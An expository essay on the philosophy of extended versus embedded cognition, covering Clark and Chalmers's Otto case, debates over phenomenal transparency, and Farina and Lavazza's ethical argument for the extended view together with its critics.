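# Farina and Lavazza's moral argument for extended cognition

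## Extended and embedded cognition, 1998 to 2021

The philosophers Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza write on cognition and the ethics of brain science. Their 2022 paper "Incorporation, Transparency and Cognitive Extension", in *Philosophy & Technology*, joined a debate that began in the late 1990s over whether a well-used tool is part of its user's mind or only an aid to it. They argue that the question remains unsettled in metaphysics, and that there is an ethical reason to count the tool as part of the mind.

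Extended cognition is the view that an outside resource, such as a notebook or phone, can be part of a person's cognitive system, the set of parts that together do the person's remembering, reasoning and perceiving. Embedded cognition is the rival view that outside resources can strongly affect thinking but are never part of it. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink, in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind* (2024), explain the contrast by distinguishing causal from constitutive contributions. A thing contributes causally to a process when it influences the process from outside, and constitutively when it is one of the parts that make up the process. For example, an oven's heat is a cause of a loaf of bread, while flour is a constituent. Both sides agree that notebooks and phones contribute causally to thinking, but they disagree about whether such things ever contribute constitutively.

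### Otto's notebook and the parity principle

The standard statement of the extended view is Clark and Chalmers's *The extended mind* (1998). They begin with Tetris, a computer game in which the player fits falling shapes into slots. Rotating a shape in imagination takes about 1000 milliseconds, while pressing a button to rotate it on the screen takes about 300. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a neural implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. The implant's work seems to be part of that player's thinking. If so, they ask what justifies treating the button differently, since the computation is the same and only its location has changed.

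They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle: an outside process counts as cognitive if we would call it cognitive were it to happen in the head. Wheeler (2013), in *Is Cognition Embedded or Extended?*, explains the reasoning using a case in which something outside the body makes a functional contribution to an intelligent performance. If we would count something inside the skull as cognitive when it made exactly the same contribution, we should count the outer part as cognitive too, because its function is the same. Insisting that location alone makes the difference would assume the point in dispute.

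Clark and Chalmers's best-known case concerns two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. This was a standing belief, as most beliefs are at any given moment. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also had the belief before he opened the notebook, since the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers. On their account, information counts as a belief because of the role it plays, and they see no reason why only something inside the body could play that role. This goes further than the Tetris example, because a belief is a mental state, not just processing.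 Philosophers often call the claim about Otto the extended mind thesis, though many use that name and "extended cognition" interchangeably.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's notebook a clear case of extended belief, since not every book contains its reader's beliefs. The resource must be a constant in the person's life, and Otto rarely acts on a matter the notebook covers without consulting it. It must be easy to access, and Otto carries the notebook and finds the entry without difficulty. The person must automatically endorse what he retrieves, as Otto does when he reads "53rd Street" and sets off without questioning the entry. Finally, he must have consciously endorsed the information in the past, and the resource must contain it because of that endorsement, as when Otto writes down an address he has just learned. Someone who looks at a guidebook once fails the condition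 of constant use. Clark and Chalmers were least sure about past endorsement, because people can perhaps acquire ordinary beliefs without consciously accepting them, for instance through subliminal perception. Later writers proposed further conditions, and some asked whether the user must also stop paying attention to the tool.

### Otto on the embedded view

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, set out the embedded view as a competitor to extended cognition. Rupert accepts that thinking depends very heavily on outside props, and in ways that earlier psychologists had not expected. Suppose a man is in a room with his best friend and no other living thing. To turn and speak to her, he does not need to keep a detailed inner picture of the room and search it for a match with her face. He can quickly scan for signs of life, because she is the only other person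 there. A psychologist who overlooked this would credit the man's brain with far more computation than it performs. Still, on the embedded view, all of the thinking is the man's own, and the room is only something he uses.

On the embedded view, Otto has no belief about which street the museum is on before he opens the notebook. He wants to go to the museum, and he believes that the notebook contains the address. He reads the entry, forms the belief that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. The notebook is a tool he uses to form that belief.

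An observer could not tell from Otto's behaviour whether this account or the extended one is correct. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street on both views, either because he already believed that the museum was there (the extended view) or because he came to believe it when he read the page (the embedded view). Both views also agree that Otto is stuck if a thief takes his notebook. The extended theorist will add that the thief has taken some of Otto's beliefs, and the embedded theorist that the thief has cut him off from a source of information.

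Clark and Chalmers had anticipated the embedded description and thought it "one step too many". It would explain everything Otto does through a belief about what the notebook contains, followed by a look at the notebook. They thought this was as pointless as explaining Inga's actions through beliefs about her own memory. Rupert's answer concerns the condition of past endorsement. Without it, he argues, the other three conditions are far too easy to meet. Anyone with a telephone can reach directory assistance, relies on it when he needs a number, and accepts what the operator tells him. Otto would then have beliefs about the telephone numbers of thousands of strangers, which Rupert considers absurd. Keeping the condition avoids this result but removes much of the motivation for the extended view. Conscious endorsement takes place inside the organism, so an inner act now determines which outside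 marks count as beliefs, and it becomes natural to describe Otto as a thinker who uses a notebook.

A defender of extended cognition can accept that privilege, since the view requires only that some parts of the mind lie outside the organism, and Rupert concedes this. He then appeals to conservatism, the rule that we should keep a modest theory if a radical one explains no more. Wheeler, who is inclined to think that extended cognition is defensible, agrees that the embedded view is the default and that its opponents bear the burden of proof.

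Rupert also saw that arguments from what it seems natural to say about Otto would not persuade anyone who lacked his intuitions ("stalemate looms", he wrote), so he turned to cognitive science. His main evidence is that people in conversation use inner memory to keep a running model of what the speakers have said so far. Someone who tried to do this on paper, writing and flipping through pages, would wreck the conversation. Rupert concludes that inner memory and written records are different kinds of thing for the purposes of explanation. Clark and Chalmers had already dismissed differences in speed and ease of access as shallow, since Inga's friend Lucy has a poor connection to her own biological memory and still has beliefs. They seem right about Lucy, but her case does not answer Rupert's doubt that a science of memory would gain anything by putting brains and notebooks in one category.

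### Causal link or constituent?

A more basic objection is that the case for extension rests on a mistake in reasoning. Adams and Aizawa open their 2010 chapter, *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by asking, as a joke, why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4. Clark's answer, they suggest, would have to be that it was coupled to a mathematician. "Coupling" in this literature usually means a close and dependable causal interaction. Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark and others of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", in which they observe that an object is coupled to a thinker and conclude that it is part of the thinker's cognitive apparatus. The nerve cells that lead to a muscle interact closely with it and make it contract, yet they are not part of the muscle. Similarly, constant use, easy access and trust may show how much Otto depends on his notebook without showing that it is part of his memory.

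Adams and Aizawa argue that whether a process is cognitive depends on the nature of the process itself, and that judging this requires a "mark of the cognitive", a criterion that separates cognitive processes from all others. They propose that cognitive processes involve non-derived content, meaning states whose meaning does not come from social convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers share a convention, whereas the patterns of firing in Inga's brain have their meaning without one. They add that cognitive processes follow causal principles of their own, such as the laws of memory formation and recall that psychologists have found, and that on present evidence these principles hold inside brains and not in tools.

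Clark (2006), in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, replied that much of the dispute came from "crossed wires". His position does not require a pencil to think. In a passage included in the blog post *"Defending the Bounds of Cognition" Revisited 2* (2010), he finds it "almost unintelligible" to call a single part cognitive, whether the part is a pencil or a neuron. A neuron does not think that 2 + 2 = 4 any more than a pencil does. For Clark, the sensible question is whether a part belongs to a system that thinks. He believes that coupling matters to the answer, since dense two-way exchange is surely part of why the two hemispheres of the brain count as components of one system. A critic can grant all of this and still ask whether any cognitive processing takes place in the notebook, or only in the rest of the system.

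Clark also attacked the proposed criterion. He argued that a person who solves a problem by picturing overlapping circles is using symbols with a conventional meaning, yet is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that convention explains how people came to have such images, not what gives the images their content. They also never required every element of a cognitive process to have non-derived content, only that the process involve some. This makes their position easier to defend but less useful against the Otto example. The notebook alone contains no non-derived content, but Otto and his notebook together do, because Otto's brain provides it. The parties disagree about whether to apply the criterion to the notebook or to the two together.

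### Why neither experiment nor explanation decides

Barker and Sprevak argued in separate papers of 2010 that no experiment can settle whether cognition is extended or embedded. Hvorecký and Miłkowski, in *Theoretical virtues of cognitive extension*, reconstruct the reasoning behind this kind of scepticism. Embedded and extended theorists who explain the same performance describe the same causal structure, made up of the brain, the notebook and the interactions between them. They differ only in whether they label the notebook part of the mind or part of the environment. Two explanations with the same causal structure are equivalent as explanations, so no result will favour one over the other. If an experimenter removes the notebook or alters an entry, the two sides already agree about what Otto will do next. Sprevak himself argues that cognitive scientists do not distinguish causal from constitutive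 relevance in their work, so philosophers cannot infer the answer from successful research.

Wheeler discusses an experiment whose result both extended and embedded theorists would expect. Susan Goldin-Meadow and colleagues (2001) had children memorise a list, work on a mathematical task, and then recall the list. Children who were free to gesture during the mathematics remembered the list significantly better than children who were told not to. Goldin-Meadow suggests that gesturing did some of the work and left more of the brain free for the list. That alone does not make the gestures part of the children's thinking. Wheeler compares his phone, which now stores the numbers that his brain used to store and may free his brain for other things, without thereby becoming part of his mind.

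When the evidence fits two theories equally, scientists often prefer the one that explains better, for example because it is simpler or unifies more phenomena. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. Murphy, in *Pluralist Explanationism and the Extended Mind*, summarises Sprevak's argument that the inference fails when a close rival has the same explanatory virtues, and that the embedded view is such a rival to the extended view. Cassinadri and Fasoli (2023), in *Rejecting the extended cognition moral narrative*, give more detail. Simplicity seems to favour the extended view, which can explain Otto and Inga in the same terms, but that view makes a stronger claim about what exists, namely that a notebook can be part of a mind. The embedded theorist avoids that claim but has to add psychological categories for processes that cross the skull. It is hard to say which view is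 simpler overall, and Barker found the appeals to simplicity in the literature brief, vague and inconclusive. Neither view has more explanatory power, because both rely on the same interaction between brain and notebook, whether or not the notebook counts as part of the mind.

Hvorecký and Miłkowski object that a theory influences which phenomenon its supporters set out to explain, so the causal structures need not coincide. They conclude that the two views do differ in their virtues, and that the extended view does worse because it threatens to let too much into the mind (the "cognitive bloat" objection), which makes general theories harder to construct. *Toward a Mechanistic Account of Extended Cognition* describes a proposal by Kaplan (2012) to draw the boundaries of cognitive systems with a theory of what makes something a component of a mechanism. This might turn the question back into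 a scientific one, but the two sides would presumably first have to agree on which phenomenon the mechanism is responsible for, and if Hvorecký and Miłkowski are right, they may not.

An accepted mark of the cognitive would help more than anything else. Cassinadri and Fasoli point out that with such a criterion we could check whether a given notebook or phone met it, and the dispute would become empirical. Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no well-established theory of what constitutes the cognitive, and Clark does not accept the one they propose. Applying the parity principle also requires some standard for judging whether an imagined inner process would be cognitive. Someone who thinks that real memory must follow the laws psychologists have found in brains could reply that Otto's notebook would not count as memory even if a surgeon placed it inside his skull.

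Some defenders of extended cognition denied that the extended and embedded views explain cognition equally well. Vold argued in 2018 that the extended view is the better explanation because it is simpler, more useful and more powerful, and she added a moral argument. Her example of usefulness, taken from the philosopher Neil Levy, is addiction, where supports in a person's surroundings can strengthen willpower. Cassinadri and Fasoli reply that neither Vold nor Levy offers a clear criterion for telling a supportive environment from a part of the mind, so the problem of cognitive bloat returns. They also think that Vold's arguments leave Barker's and Sprevak's analysis unanswered. The addiction case seems to support them, since a clinician who held the embedded view could recommend the same changes to a patient's surroundings for the same reasons.

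Farina and Lavazza start from this stalemate. They blame it partly on unresolved questions about transparency and partly on too much metaphysics, and they propose comparing the ethical implications of the two views instead. Their argument requires the views to be really tied, but a reader who accepts Rupert's rule of conservatism already has a reason to stay with the embedded view, apart from any moral consideration.

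## Incorporation and transparency as tests of cognitive extension

Even if some tools are parts of minds, most are not, so defenders of extended cognition need a way to tell when incorporation takes place, that is, when a tool becomes a working part of its user's cognitive system. Clark and Chalmers offered the four conditions that Otto's notebook meets. Farina and Lavazza report in a note that the philosopher Kim Sterelny thought these too easy to satisfy, because they did not separate tools that merely help a person think from tools that are part of the person's mind. In 2010 he proposed a further condition, entrenchment and personalisation, which roughly means that the tool and its user have adapted to each other over time. A notebook that Otto has kept for years in his own shorthand would meet this condition, but a printed street guide probably would not, even if he carried it everywhere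 and trusted it completely.

In *Thinking in the Cloud*, Clowes (2014) built on Sterelny's work and added a condition he called epistemic possession. He was writing about online storage and the portable devices that let people record and retrieve more and more information about their lives. Such a service can be always at hand, trusted and tailored to its user, yet hold a great deal that she has never taken in. Judging by its name, the new condition presumably requires that she possess the information as knowledge, not just be able to look it up.

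### The hammer, the cane and the body schema

Other writers looked for a test in the user's experience, drawing on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. Martin Heidegger observed in 1927 that while the work goes well, a skilled carpenter thinks about the table she is building and does not notice her hammer as an object with a certain weight and shape. If the hammer breaks, she notices it again, as something to repair. A novice has to think about the hammer from the start, because he must work out how to swing it as well as how to join the wood.

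In 1945, Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the example of a blind person with a cane. A beginner feels vibrations in her palm and infers that she has reached the pavement, whereas a practised user feels the pavement at the tip of the cane. Philosophers call this phenomenal transparency, meaning that a skilled user attends to the task and not to the tool. Wheeler (2018), in *The reappearing tool*, adds the case of blind people who wear a camera connected to vibrators on the back, abdomen or thigh. After brief practice, they can judge the number, relative size and position of distant objects and reach out for them, and they normally no longer feel the vibrations. Some can feel them again with deliberate effort, but they then lose their experience of the objects.

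Brain research seems to support the idea that skilled users incorporate their tools. The body schema is the brain's representation of the body for controlling movement, such as the automatic adjustment of the fingers as a hand closes on a cup. In *Transparency and the Phenomenology of Extended Cognition*, Andrada cites Maravita and Iriki (2004), who found changes in how macaques' brains represented the body after the animals learned to use a tool. Facchin writes in *Phenomenal transparency, Cognitive extension, and Predictive processing* that a few minutes of repeated use can be enough to change the schema in people. In their companion paper, *Mind embedded or extended*, Farina and Lavazza treat this plasticity as one of two ideas that underlie the dispute.

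Facchin notes that researchers waver over whether the findings show that the brain represents the tool itself or only that it revises its representation of the body. Some experiments show only a shift in the boundary between near and far space, and that boundary also shifts when a barrier blocks a person's reach, with no tool involved. Even if a tool is incorporated into the body schema, that does not make it part of the mind. Facchin imagines a rake made of nerve tissue that protrudes from someone's head. It would work like a limb, and we do not usually count limbs as parts of a cognitive system. By the parity principle, an ordinary rake does not count either, however well its owner handles it.

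### Four meanings of "transparency"

Andrada takes two further notions from the philosopher Richard Heersmink. Procedural transparency is how easily, and with how little conscious attention, a person operates a tool. Informational transparency is how easily she interprets what the tool presents to her. Otto's notebook is procedurally but not informationally transparent if he finds the right page without thinking but struggles to make out a smudged entry.

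Writers disagree about how these notions relate to phenomenal transparency. Andrada regards procedural transparency as the traditional notion, drawn from examples such as the hammer and the cane. Facchin considers it only one component of phenomenal transparency, because the user must also encounter the world through the tool. An expert chess player may move the pieces easily, but she does not encounter the world through them. He adds that phenomenal transparency is all-or-nothing, although ease of use comes in degrees. In *On haptic and motor incorporation of tools and other objects*, Almeida, Kastrup and Herkenhoff Carijó (2013) hold that transparency itself comes in degrees.

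In discussions of AI, transparency usually means that people can find out how a system works. Wheeler points out that this is independent of phenomenal transparency. An engineer may fully understand a broken device that keeps interrupting her work, and someone may smoothly use a device whose workings nobody can explain.

### Why transparency might be necessary

Wheeler says he aims to explore, not defend, the claim that a tool must be phenomenally transparent to become part of the user's mind. When hearing goes well, a person experiences the world through her ears without experiencing the ears themselves as objects. A practised cane user experiences the world through her cane in the same way, so the boundary between her and the world she confronts now lies at the cane's tip. If she notices the cane as an object, it belongs to that world and cannot also be part of what she confronts the world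 with. On this account, transparency is only a necessary condition, and Wheeler knows of nobody who openly claims that it is sufficient.

Clark also used transparency to answer the embedded account of Otto. He argued that Otto consults the notebook automatically and without deliberation, just as Inga consults her memory, so there is no need for a separate belief about what the notebook contains. But in 2008 he called experience "no more than a clue" to whether a mind extends (quoted in Smart, Andrada and Clowes, *Phenomenal transparency and the extended mind*, 2022).

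If transparency is necessary for cognitive extension, a mind's boundaries can change from moment to moment. A cane user's mind extends to the pavement while she walks smoothly, but only to her skin when the cane cracks and she notices it. Wheeler thinks we should not worry about this. Rupert would disagree, because he believes theories of mind should track the lasting set of parts that psychologists find in their models, not temporary props.

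The transparency requirement also has consequences for design. Wheeler describes an image classifier that had learned to recognise cars but failed on pictures altered too slightly for a person to see. He imagines a wearable assistant that uses such a system to classify situations and people for its owner. If she used it transparently, she might never notice that its categories differed from hers, and its classifications would be on the way to counting as her own unconscious beliefs. He recommends that designers make such devices noticeable without making them hard to use. If cognitive extension requires transparency, following this recommendation means choosing embedded over extended cognition for these devices in order to protect the user.

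### Arguments against the requirement

Facchin turns the parity principle, the extended theorists' own tool, against the transparency requirement:

1. Internal resources can be parts of a person's cognitive system without being phenomenally transparent.
2. Internal and external resources must meet the same standard.
3. Therefore, external resources can be parts of a person's cognitive system without being phenomenally transparent.

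Facchin supports the first premise with a story by Daniel Dennett. The Pentagon sends Dennett to recover a buried warhead whose radiation harms only nerve tissue, so surgeons first move his brain to a vat and connect it to his body by radio. Before he leaves, Dennett looks at his own brain, and when he switches off its transmitter, he collapses. He is attending to his brain, so it is not transparent to him, but it would be absurd to say that it has left his cognitive system, since nothing else is available to do his thinking. For readers who distrust science fiction, Facchin adds the example of neurofeedback devices, which let people watch and control some of their own brain activity on a screen.

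Wheeler anticipated this difficulty. Dropping the second premise and requiring transparency only of external resources would avoid it, but would give up the equal treatment of internal and external resources on which the extended view relies. He preferred to say that the neurofeedback user's brain is both transparent and visible, since she still experiences the world through it and that world now includes her brain. Facchin finds this incoherent, because he defines a transparent resource as one the user is not attending to.

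Facchin also rejects the weaker view that transparency is a reliable sign, though not a strict requirement, that a tool extends the mind. He argues that transparency is missing from the standard examples of extended cognition. Tetris players watch the falling shapes, and a person who multiplies 398 by 72 on paper looks at the numerals. Neither seems to encounter the world through these things. People do use hammers and rakes transparently, but for tasks that are not cognitive.

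Andrada questions whether even bodies are transparent to their owners. She draws on the feminist philosopher Iris Young, who wrote that some women in industrial Western societies often experience their bodies as a burden. Someone who experiences her body this way notices it, so Andrada asks why a notebook should have to be transparent if its owner's body is not. She does not conclude that these women cannot extend their minds. She also doubts that skill and attention exclude each other, and mentions a classical guitarist who attends to his movements and thinks about them while he performs. She suggests that a tool which extends the mind may have a different feel, made up of familiarity, fluency and perhaps a wish to protect it.

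### Looking at a tool and relying on it

In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Hauser and Naeem defend the transparency requirement by revising it. They think its critics and some of its supporters have confused being conscious of a resource with needing to be conscious of it to use it. Only the second makes a resource opaque in the sense that matters for extension.

Their example is a calculator. A new user who wants the sum of two numbers must first find the buttons and make sense of the display, so she can reach the sum only by attending to the device's physical properties. A practised user keeps her attention on the numbers from intending to find the sum to grasping the answer. She might notice a scratch on the case, but her use would still be transparent because her adding does not depend on noticing it. This also suggests a reply to the example of written multiplication.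 A person can attend to the numbers that her marks stand for without relying on attention to the marks as ink.

Hauser and Naeem answer the case of Dennett's brain with another case. A scientist connects her own brain to a scanner and studies it on a monitor. She attends to her brain, but she thinks with it exactly as she did before. If she wrongly believed the scan to be someone else's, her experience could be just the same, and looking at another person's brain clearly does not change how she uses her own. Her brain is therefore transparent in use while she looks at it, and so is Dennett's. This seems right, and it answers the charge that Wheeler's earlier reply is incoherent.

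Neurofeedback is a harder case for Hauser and Naeem. If the scientist uses the display to suppress her alpha waves, a type of brain rhythm, she does rely on attending to her brain, and they accept that she uses it opaquely for this purpose. They still count her brain as part of her mind because they apply the transparency requirement to processes rather than to whole objects, and most of the processes that run through her brain remain transparent.

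Hauser and Naeem treat Tetris in the same way. They say that rotating a shape to see whether it will fit is a transparent process, and that only putting it in place requires attention to the shape. They admit that this needs further experiments. Their present evidence is that players seem unaware of what their exploratory rotations are for, which is weak support because a player can be unaware of why she turns a shape and still have to look at it to see whether it fits.

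The requirement is also harder to justify for calculators. It drew its appeal from the cane, which moves the boundary between user and world outwards. A calculator does not move this boundary, since nobody perceives or acts on her surroundings through it. Hauser and Naeem say that in such cases the boundary disappears for the task. If so, the argument from the cane does not apply directly to calculators and notebooks, the tools most at issue in the debate about extended cognition.

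### What remains of the case against transparency

The revised requirement answers the counterexample of Dennett's brain, but it does less well with Andrada's cases. Hauser and Naeem agree that a body is not transparent to a woman who finds it burdensome, and they do not return to the example. They could say that she still does most things without relying on attention to her body. The guitarist is a harder case, because his good playing seems to depend on attention to his own movements. However, both cases concern the body, and if limbs are not parts of the cognitive system, neither case shows that something cognitive can be opaque. They do show that skill does not guarantee transparency, which weakens any argument that starts from how experts experience their tools.

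Smart and colleagues raise a deeper objection by denying that experience bears on what is a constituent of what. We can tell that a piston is part of a car's engine without asking about anyone's experience. Researchers have proposed that spiders' cognition extends beyond their bodies, and they can examine the proposal without knowing whether spiders have experiences. We would also explain Otto's behaviour by the same beliefs if he turned out to have no conscious experience. Hauser and Naeem list Smart and colleagues among their opponents but do not answer these arguments. They could reply to the first that cognition, unlike an engine, belongs to a subject with a boundary between itself and the world. They would still have to show that the boundary a subject experiences is the real boundary of its cognitive system, and Clark, for one, refused to argue from how things seem in that way.

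Smart and colleagues also explain why transparency seemed important. When a pen breaks in the middle of a long multiplication, the user notices it, and it stops being part of the calculation. Wheeler holds that the pen stops being part of her mind because it has lost its transparency. Smart and colleagues reply that the breakage causes both the loss of transparency and the end of the pen's role in the calculation. Similarly, if someone uses pen and paper fluently, we say that she can do long multiplication, but if she struggles with them, we doubt whether she can use the tools. On their account, transparency accompanies the skill that leads us to credit her with the ability, but does not make the tools part of her mind. This explains the examples at least as well as a transparency requirement does, and it also allows for extended cognition in spiders.

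Hauser and Naeem count Farina and Lavazza among those who reject the transparency requirement, though they discuss only the other critics' cases. This would be a change of mind for Farina, since Facchin lists a 2012 paper by Farina and Julian Kiverstein among the works that support the requirement. Farina and Lavazza blame the stalemate partly on what they call "dimensions of transparency", but agreement about transparency would probably not have ended it. A necessary condition can only rule tools out, so an embedded theorist can accept that the cane is transparent and still deny that it is part of anyone's mind. Farina and Lavazza are right that the two sides need some other way to decide, but they seem to overestimate how much the dispute about transparency contributed to the stalemate.

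## The moral case for the extended view and its critics, 2022 to 2023

### From moral preference to fact

Farina and Lavazza turn to ethics for the decision that metaphysics has not delivered. Cassinadri and Fasoli quote the passage that contains their central step. Its reasoning, with the conclusions spelled out, is as follows:

1. Metaphysics cannot decide between the extended and the embedded view.
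2. Where metaphysics cannot decide, our moral preferences may guide our choice.
3. Adopting the extended view has morally preferable consequences.
4. Therefore, we may adopt the extended view.
5. We may also take the view we find ethically preferable as a description of the facts, although we cannot be certain that the facts match our preference.
6. Therefore, we may hold that some tools really are parts of their users' minds.

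The first four steps concern which view to adopt, and people often reason this way when they lack proof. A court that cannot establish whether a man committed a burglary acquits him, because punishing an innocent person is worse than freeing a guilty one. The fifth step goes further by drawing a conclusion about what is true, as if the court took the badness of punishing the innocent as evidence that the man was at home that night.

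Guido Cassinadri criticised this step in a reply in the same journal later in 2022. He had done a research project under Farina's supervision the year before, and he credits Farina with introducing him to the debate. Cassinadri used the term "methodological assumption" for the premise that we should accept the morally and practically preferable view of the mind as the description of it. Farina and Lavazza's wording is a little weaker, since they write only that we "can" do this.

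Cassinadri and Fasoli object that the assumption reverses the naturalistic fallacy. That fallacy is to infer how things ought to be merely from how they are, whereas relying on the assumption means inferring how things are from what would be good. They add that nobody who relies on the assumption has tried to justify it. Farina and Lavazza's admission of uncertainty does not remove the problem. A lost hiker's family would much prefer her to be alive, but their preference does not make that any more likely.

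Vold (2018), in *Overcoming Deadlock*, reports Neil Levy's argument that the extended view's usefulness is evidence for its truth, since the view would not yield successful strategies against addiction if it were false. But practical success supports a theory only against rivals that would have led us to expect failure, and the same strategies follow from the embedded view.

Cassinadri and Fasoli consider a better defence on behalf of other supporters of the extended view. In an "ameliorative project", philosophers choose between concepts partly by asking which will improve people's lives. Howard and Aas describe projects of this kind on race and gender, in which a model does better if it helps to combat racism and sexism. Perhaps we should likewise draw the boundary of the mind wherever it best serves people with cognitive disabilities. The fifth step would then no longer be wishful thinking,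 because there would be no independent fact about the boundary for us to get wrong. We would be deciding where it lies, as a legislature decides who counts as next of kin.

However, this defence does not fit what Farina and Lavazza wrote. They say we are not certain whether the facts match our preferences, which makes sense only if there are facts that might not match. The defence also makes the argument depend entirely on the third step, the claim that the extended view has better consequences, and not all moral considerations support that claim. Clowes and colleagues note that it may be easier to assign responsibility for misusing a tool if we regard the tool as separate from its user. If moral preference decided where minds end, we would have to weigh this advantage against those of the extended view, and the boundary would move whenever the balance changed.

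### Do tools diminish their users?

One of Farina and Lavazza's arguments for the third step concerns the old worry that relying on tools weakens our own abilities. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that people who rely on writing will let their memories weaken. The writer Nicholas Carr made a similar complaint about the internet in 2008. Cassinadri and Fasoli give the example of satellite navigation, which requires much less of its users than a paper map does, and a sense of direction needs practice to stay sharp.

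Clowes argued in 2013 that such pessimism comes from placing the mind wholly inside the head. On the embedded view, every task we hand over to a device leaves the mind with less to do, as if it were being "steadily off-loaded and dissipated into our tools". If the device can become part of the mind, the mind loses nothing when we hand over the task. Farina and Lavazza adopt this argument, writing that "we actively incorporate the tools we use into our cognitive repertoire" and that we can become smarter by doing so.

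Suppose a woman has relied on her phone for directions for ten years. She now reaches unfamiliar addresses more reliably than she used to, but she gets lost when the battery dies. Extended and embedded theorists can agree on these facts. The extended theorist will say that the system made up of the woman and her phone has improved, and the embedded theorist will say that she has lost a skill and gained a good tool. Both descriptions leave open whether she is better off overall. Cassinadri and Fasoli conclude that the distinction between extended and embedded cognition does not correspond to the distinction between enhancement and diminishment. Clowes had been cautious, writing that the embedded view suggests diminishment but perhaps does not require it.

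Cassinadri and Fasoli also object on moral grounds. They think the argument works only if completing a task with outside help is worse than completing it by one's own powers. They trace this premise to what the philosopher Soran Reader called agential bias, the idea that human dignity lies in acting and not in being acted upon. They call the resulting picture of agency ableist, meaning that it treats disability as a deviation from the able-bodied norm and as less worthy. On this reading, Farina and Lavazza remove the supposed shame of dependence by counting the thing a person depends on as part of her. Cassinadri and Fasoli would rather deny that dependence is shameful, since everyone's independence rests on a long history of support from other people and from tools.

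The charge of ableism seems too strong. People can want an achievement to be their own without thinking less of those who need help, just as a climber can refuse bottled oxygen without despising those who use it. But the objection exposes a gap in the argument. If Farina and Lavazza value only what people are able to do, the embedded theorist can agree that tools let people do more. To favour the extended view, Farina and Lavazza also need to argue that it is better for the tool's contribution to belong to the person.

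### Protection and treatment

Farina and Lavazza's argument from better protection concerns moral status, the standing that makes a being's interests matter for its own sake. According to Cassinadri and Fasoli, Farina and Lavazza assume that individuals with sophisticated cognitive capacities have full moral status. They then argue that the extended view better protects people who rely on outside resources to think, presumably because it counts the capacities these resources provide as those people's own.

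Cassinadri objects that the argument protects dependent people only if they would otherwise lack full moral status. The objection draws on what philosophers call the problem of marginal cases, which is that if moral status requires sophisticated capacities, infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities seem not to have it fully. Two men might have the same severe memory loss, but one relies on a notebook, as Otto does, and the other has never managed to use one. The extended view may secure the first man's status, but it does nothing for the second, who needs protection more. A moral theory that gave full status to every human being would protect both men without relying on any claim about notebooks. The objection seems decisive against this form of the argument.

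Cassinadri also criticises an argument from better treatment, which presumably makes a similar claim about the care and support that people with cognitive disabilities receive. Vold explains an argument of this kind that Drayson and Clark had developed. Restorative rehabilitation tries to repair the damaged part of the brain, while compensatory rehabilitation achieves the same results by other means, such as photographs and labels that help a patient remember. Drayson and Clark argue that an embedded theorist must regard compensation as second best, because on that view restoring the mind requires repairing the brain. An extended theorist can count both kinds of rehabilitation as ways of restoring the mind.

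Their main example is a group of people with Alzheimer's disease in St. Louis who were managing alone, although standard tests suggested they should have been living in full-care hospitals. Researchers who visited found their homes full of message centres, labelled photographs of family and friends, books that recorded new events and plans, and open storage that kept kitchen tools and chequebooks in sight. Patients like these often get much worse after a move to an institution. Drayson and Clark compare such a move to inflicting new brain damage, and Vold thinks the decline is hard to explain on the embedded view.

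There is no obvious reason why the embedded view should struggle here. Embedded theorists would expect patients to get worse when they lose the supports their thinking depends on, and would have the same reasons to test patients at home and keep them there. They also need not rank restoring brain function above compensating for its loss. If what matters is whether patients can live as they wish, labels that let them do so are as good as a repaired brain, whether or not the labels are part of the mind.

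The extended description might even harm the people it is meant to help. Cassinadri and Fasoli argue that society has to recognise cognitive deficits, not hide them, so that the welfare state can provide for people who have them. An official who believed that a woman's labels and notebooks had fully restored her mind might conclude that she no longer needed support. The extended view doesn't have to lead to that conclusion, since an extended theorist can reply that if the labels and notebooks are part of her mind, they need looking after too.

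### Progress, inclusion and transhumanism

Farina and Lavazza sum up the moral advantage of the extended view by calling it more progressive and more inclusive than its rival. They use "progressive" to mean open to positive change in new directions, and "inclusive" to mean allowing for "vastness and a plurality of ends and ways of flourishing", together with people's autonomy in their choices. The extended view seems to fit both descriptions. If a mind can take in new parts, people can change what they are by choosing what to think with, and there need not be one correct way for a human mind to be put together.

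These values link their paper to transhumanism. *The Extended Mind Thesis and the Transhumanist Ideal of Cognitive Enhancement* (Rivera-Novoa, 2024) describes transhumanism as the ideal of using technology to enhance and even surpass the human species. Some transhumanists hope to upload human minds to machines. Others want to combine the body with devices, and the extended view suits this more modest aim. In Rivera-Novoa's reconstruction of the argument, if a mind extends into an object, then thinking depends on a system that includes the object. Improving the object would then improve the system, so better technology would make for better cognition. Leading transhumanists rarely cite the extended mind thesis, but he finds it implicit in their work, for example where Bostrom and Sandberg describe software that is becoming less an external tool than an "exoself".

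Farina and Lavazza develop the link in their companion paper in *Synthese*, also published in 2022. They start from the plasticity of the body schema and the idea of *homo faber*, the human being as a maker of tools. They draw on transhumanism and on posthumanism, a family of views on which there is no sharp line between human beings and the rest of the world, including machines. They conclude that the extended view is preferable anthropologically and more desirable morally and socially. They also hope to persuade transhumanists and posthumanists to take up the extended mind thesis in their own debates.

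Rivera-Novoa doubts that the argument supports the transhumanist ideal. He argues that people who rely too much on technology may lose the experience of recalling, calculating or inferring for themselves, and that this loss is a symptom of no longer being able to do these things unaided. Even so, the argument he reconstructs could be sound. A better calculator improves the system it belongs to, even if its user forgets how to add. Whether this is progress depends on whether we care about the whole system or about what the user can do alone, and the extended view does not settle that question. Farina and Lavazza's definition has the same gap, because it refers to *positive* change and so needs a separate standard for what counts as positive.

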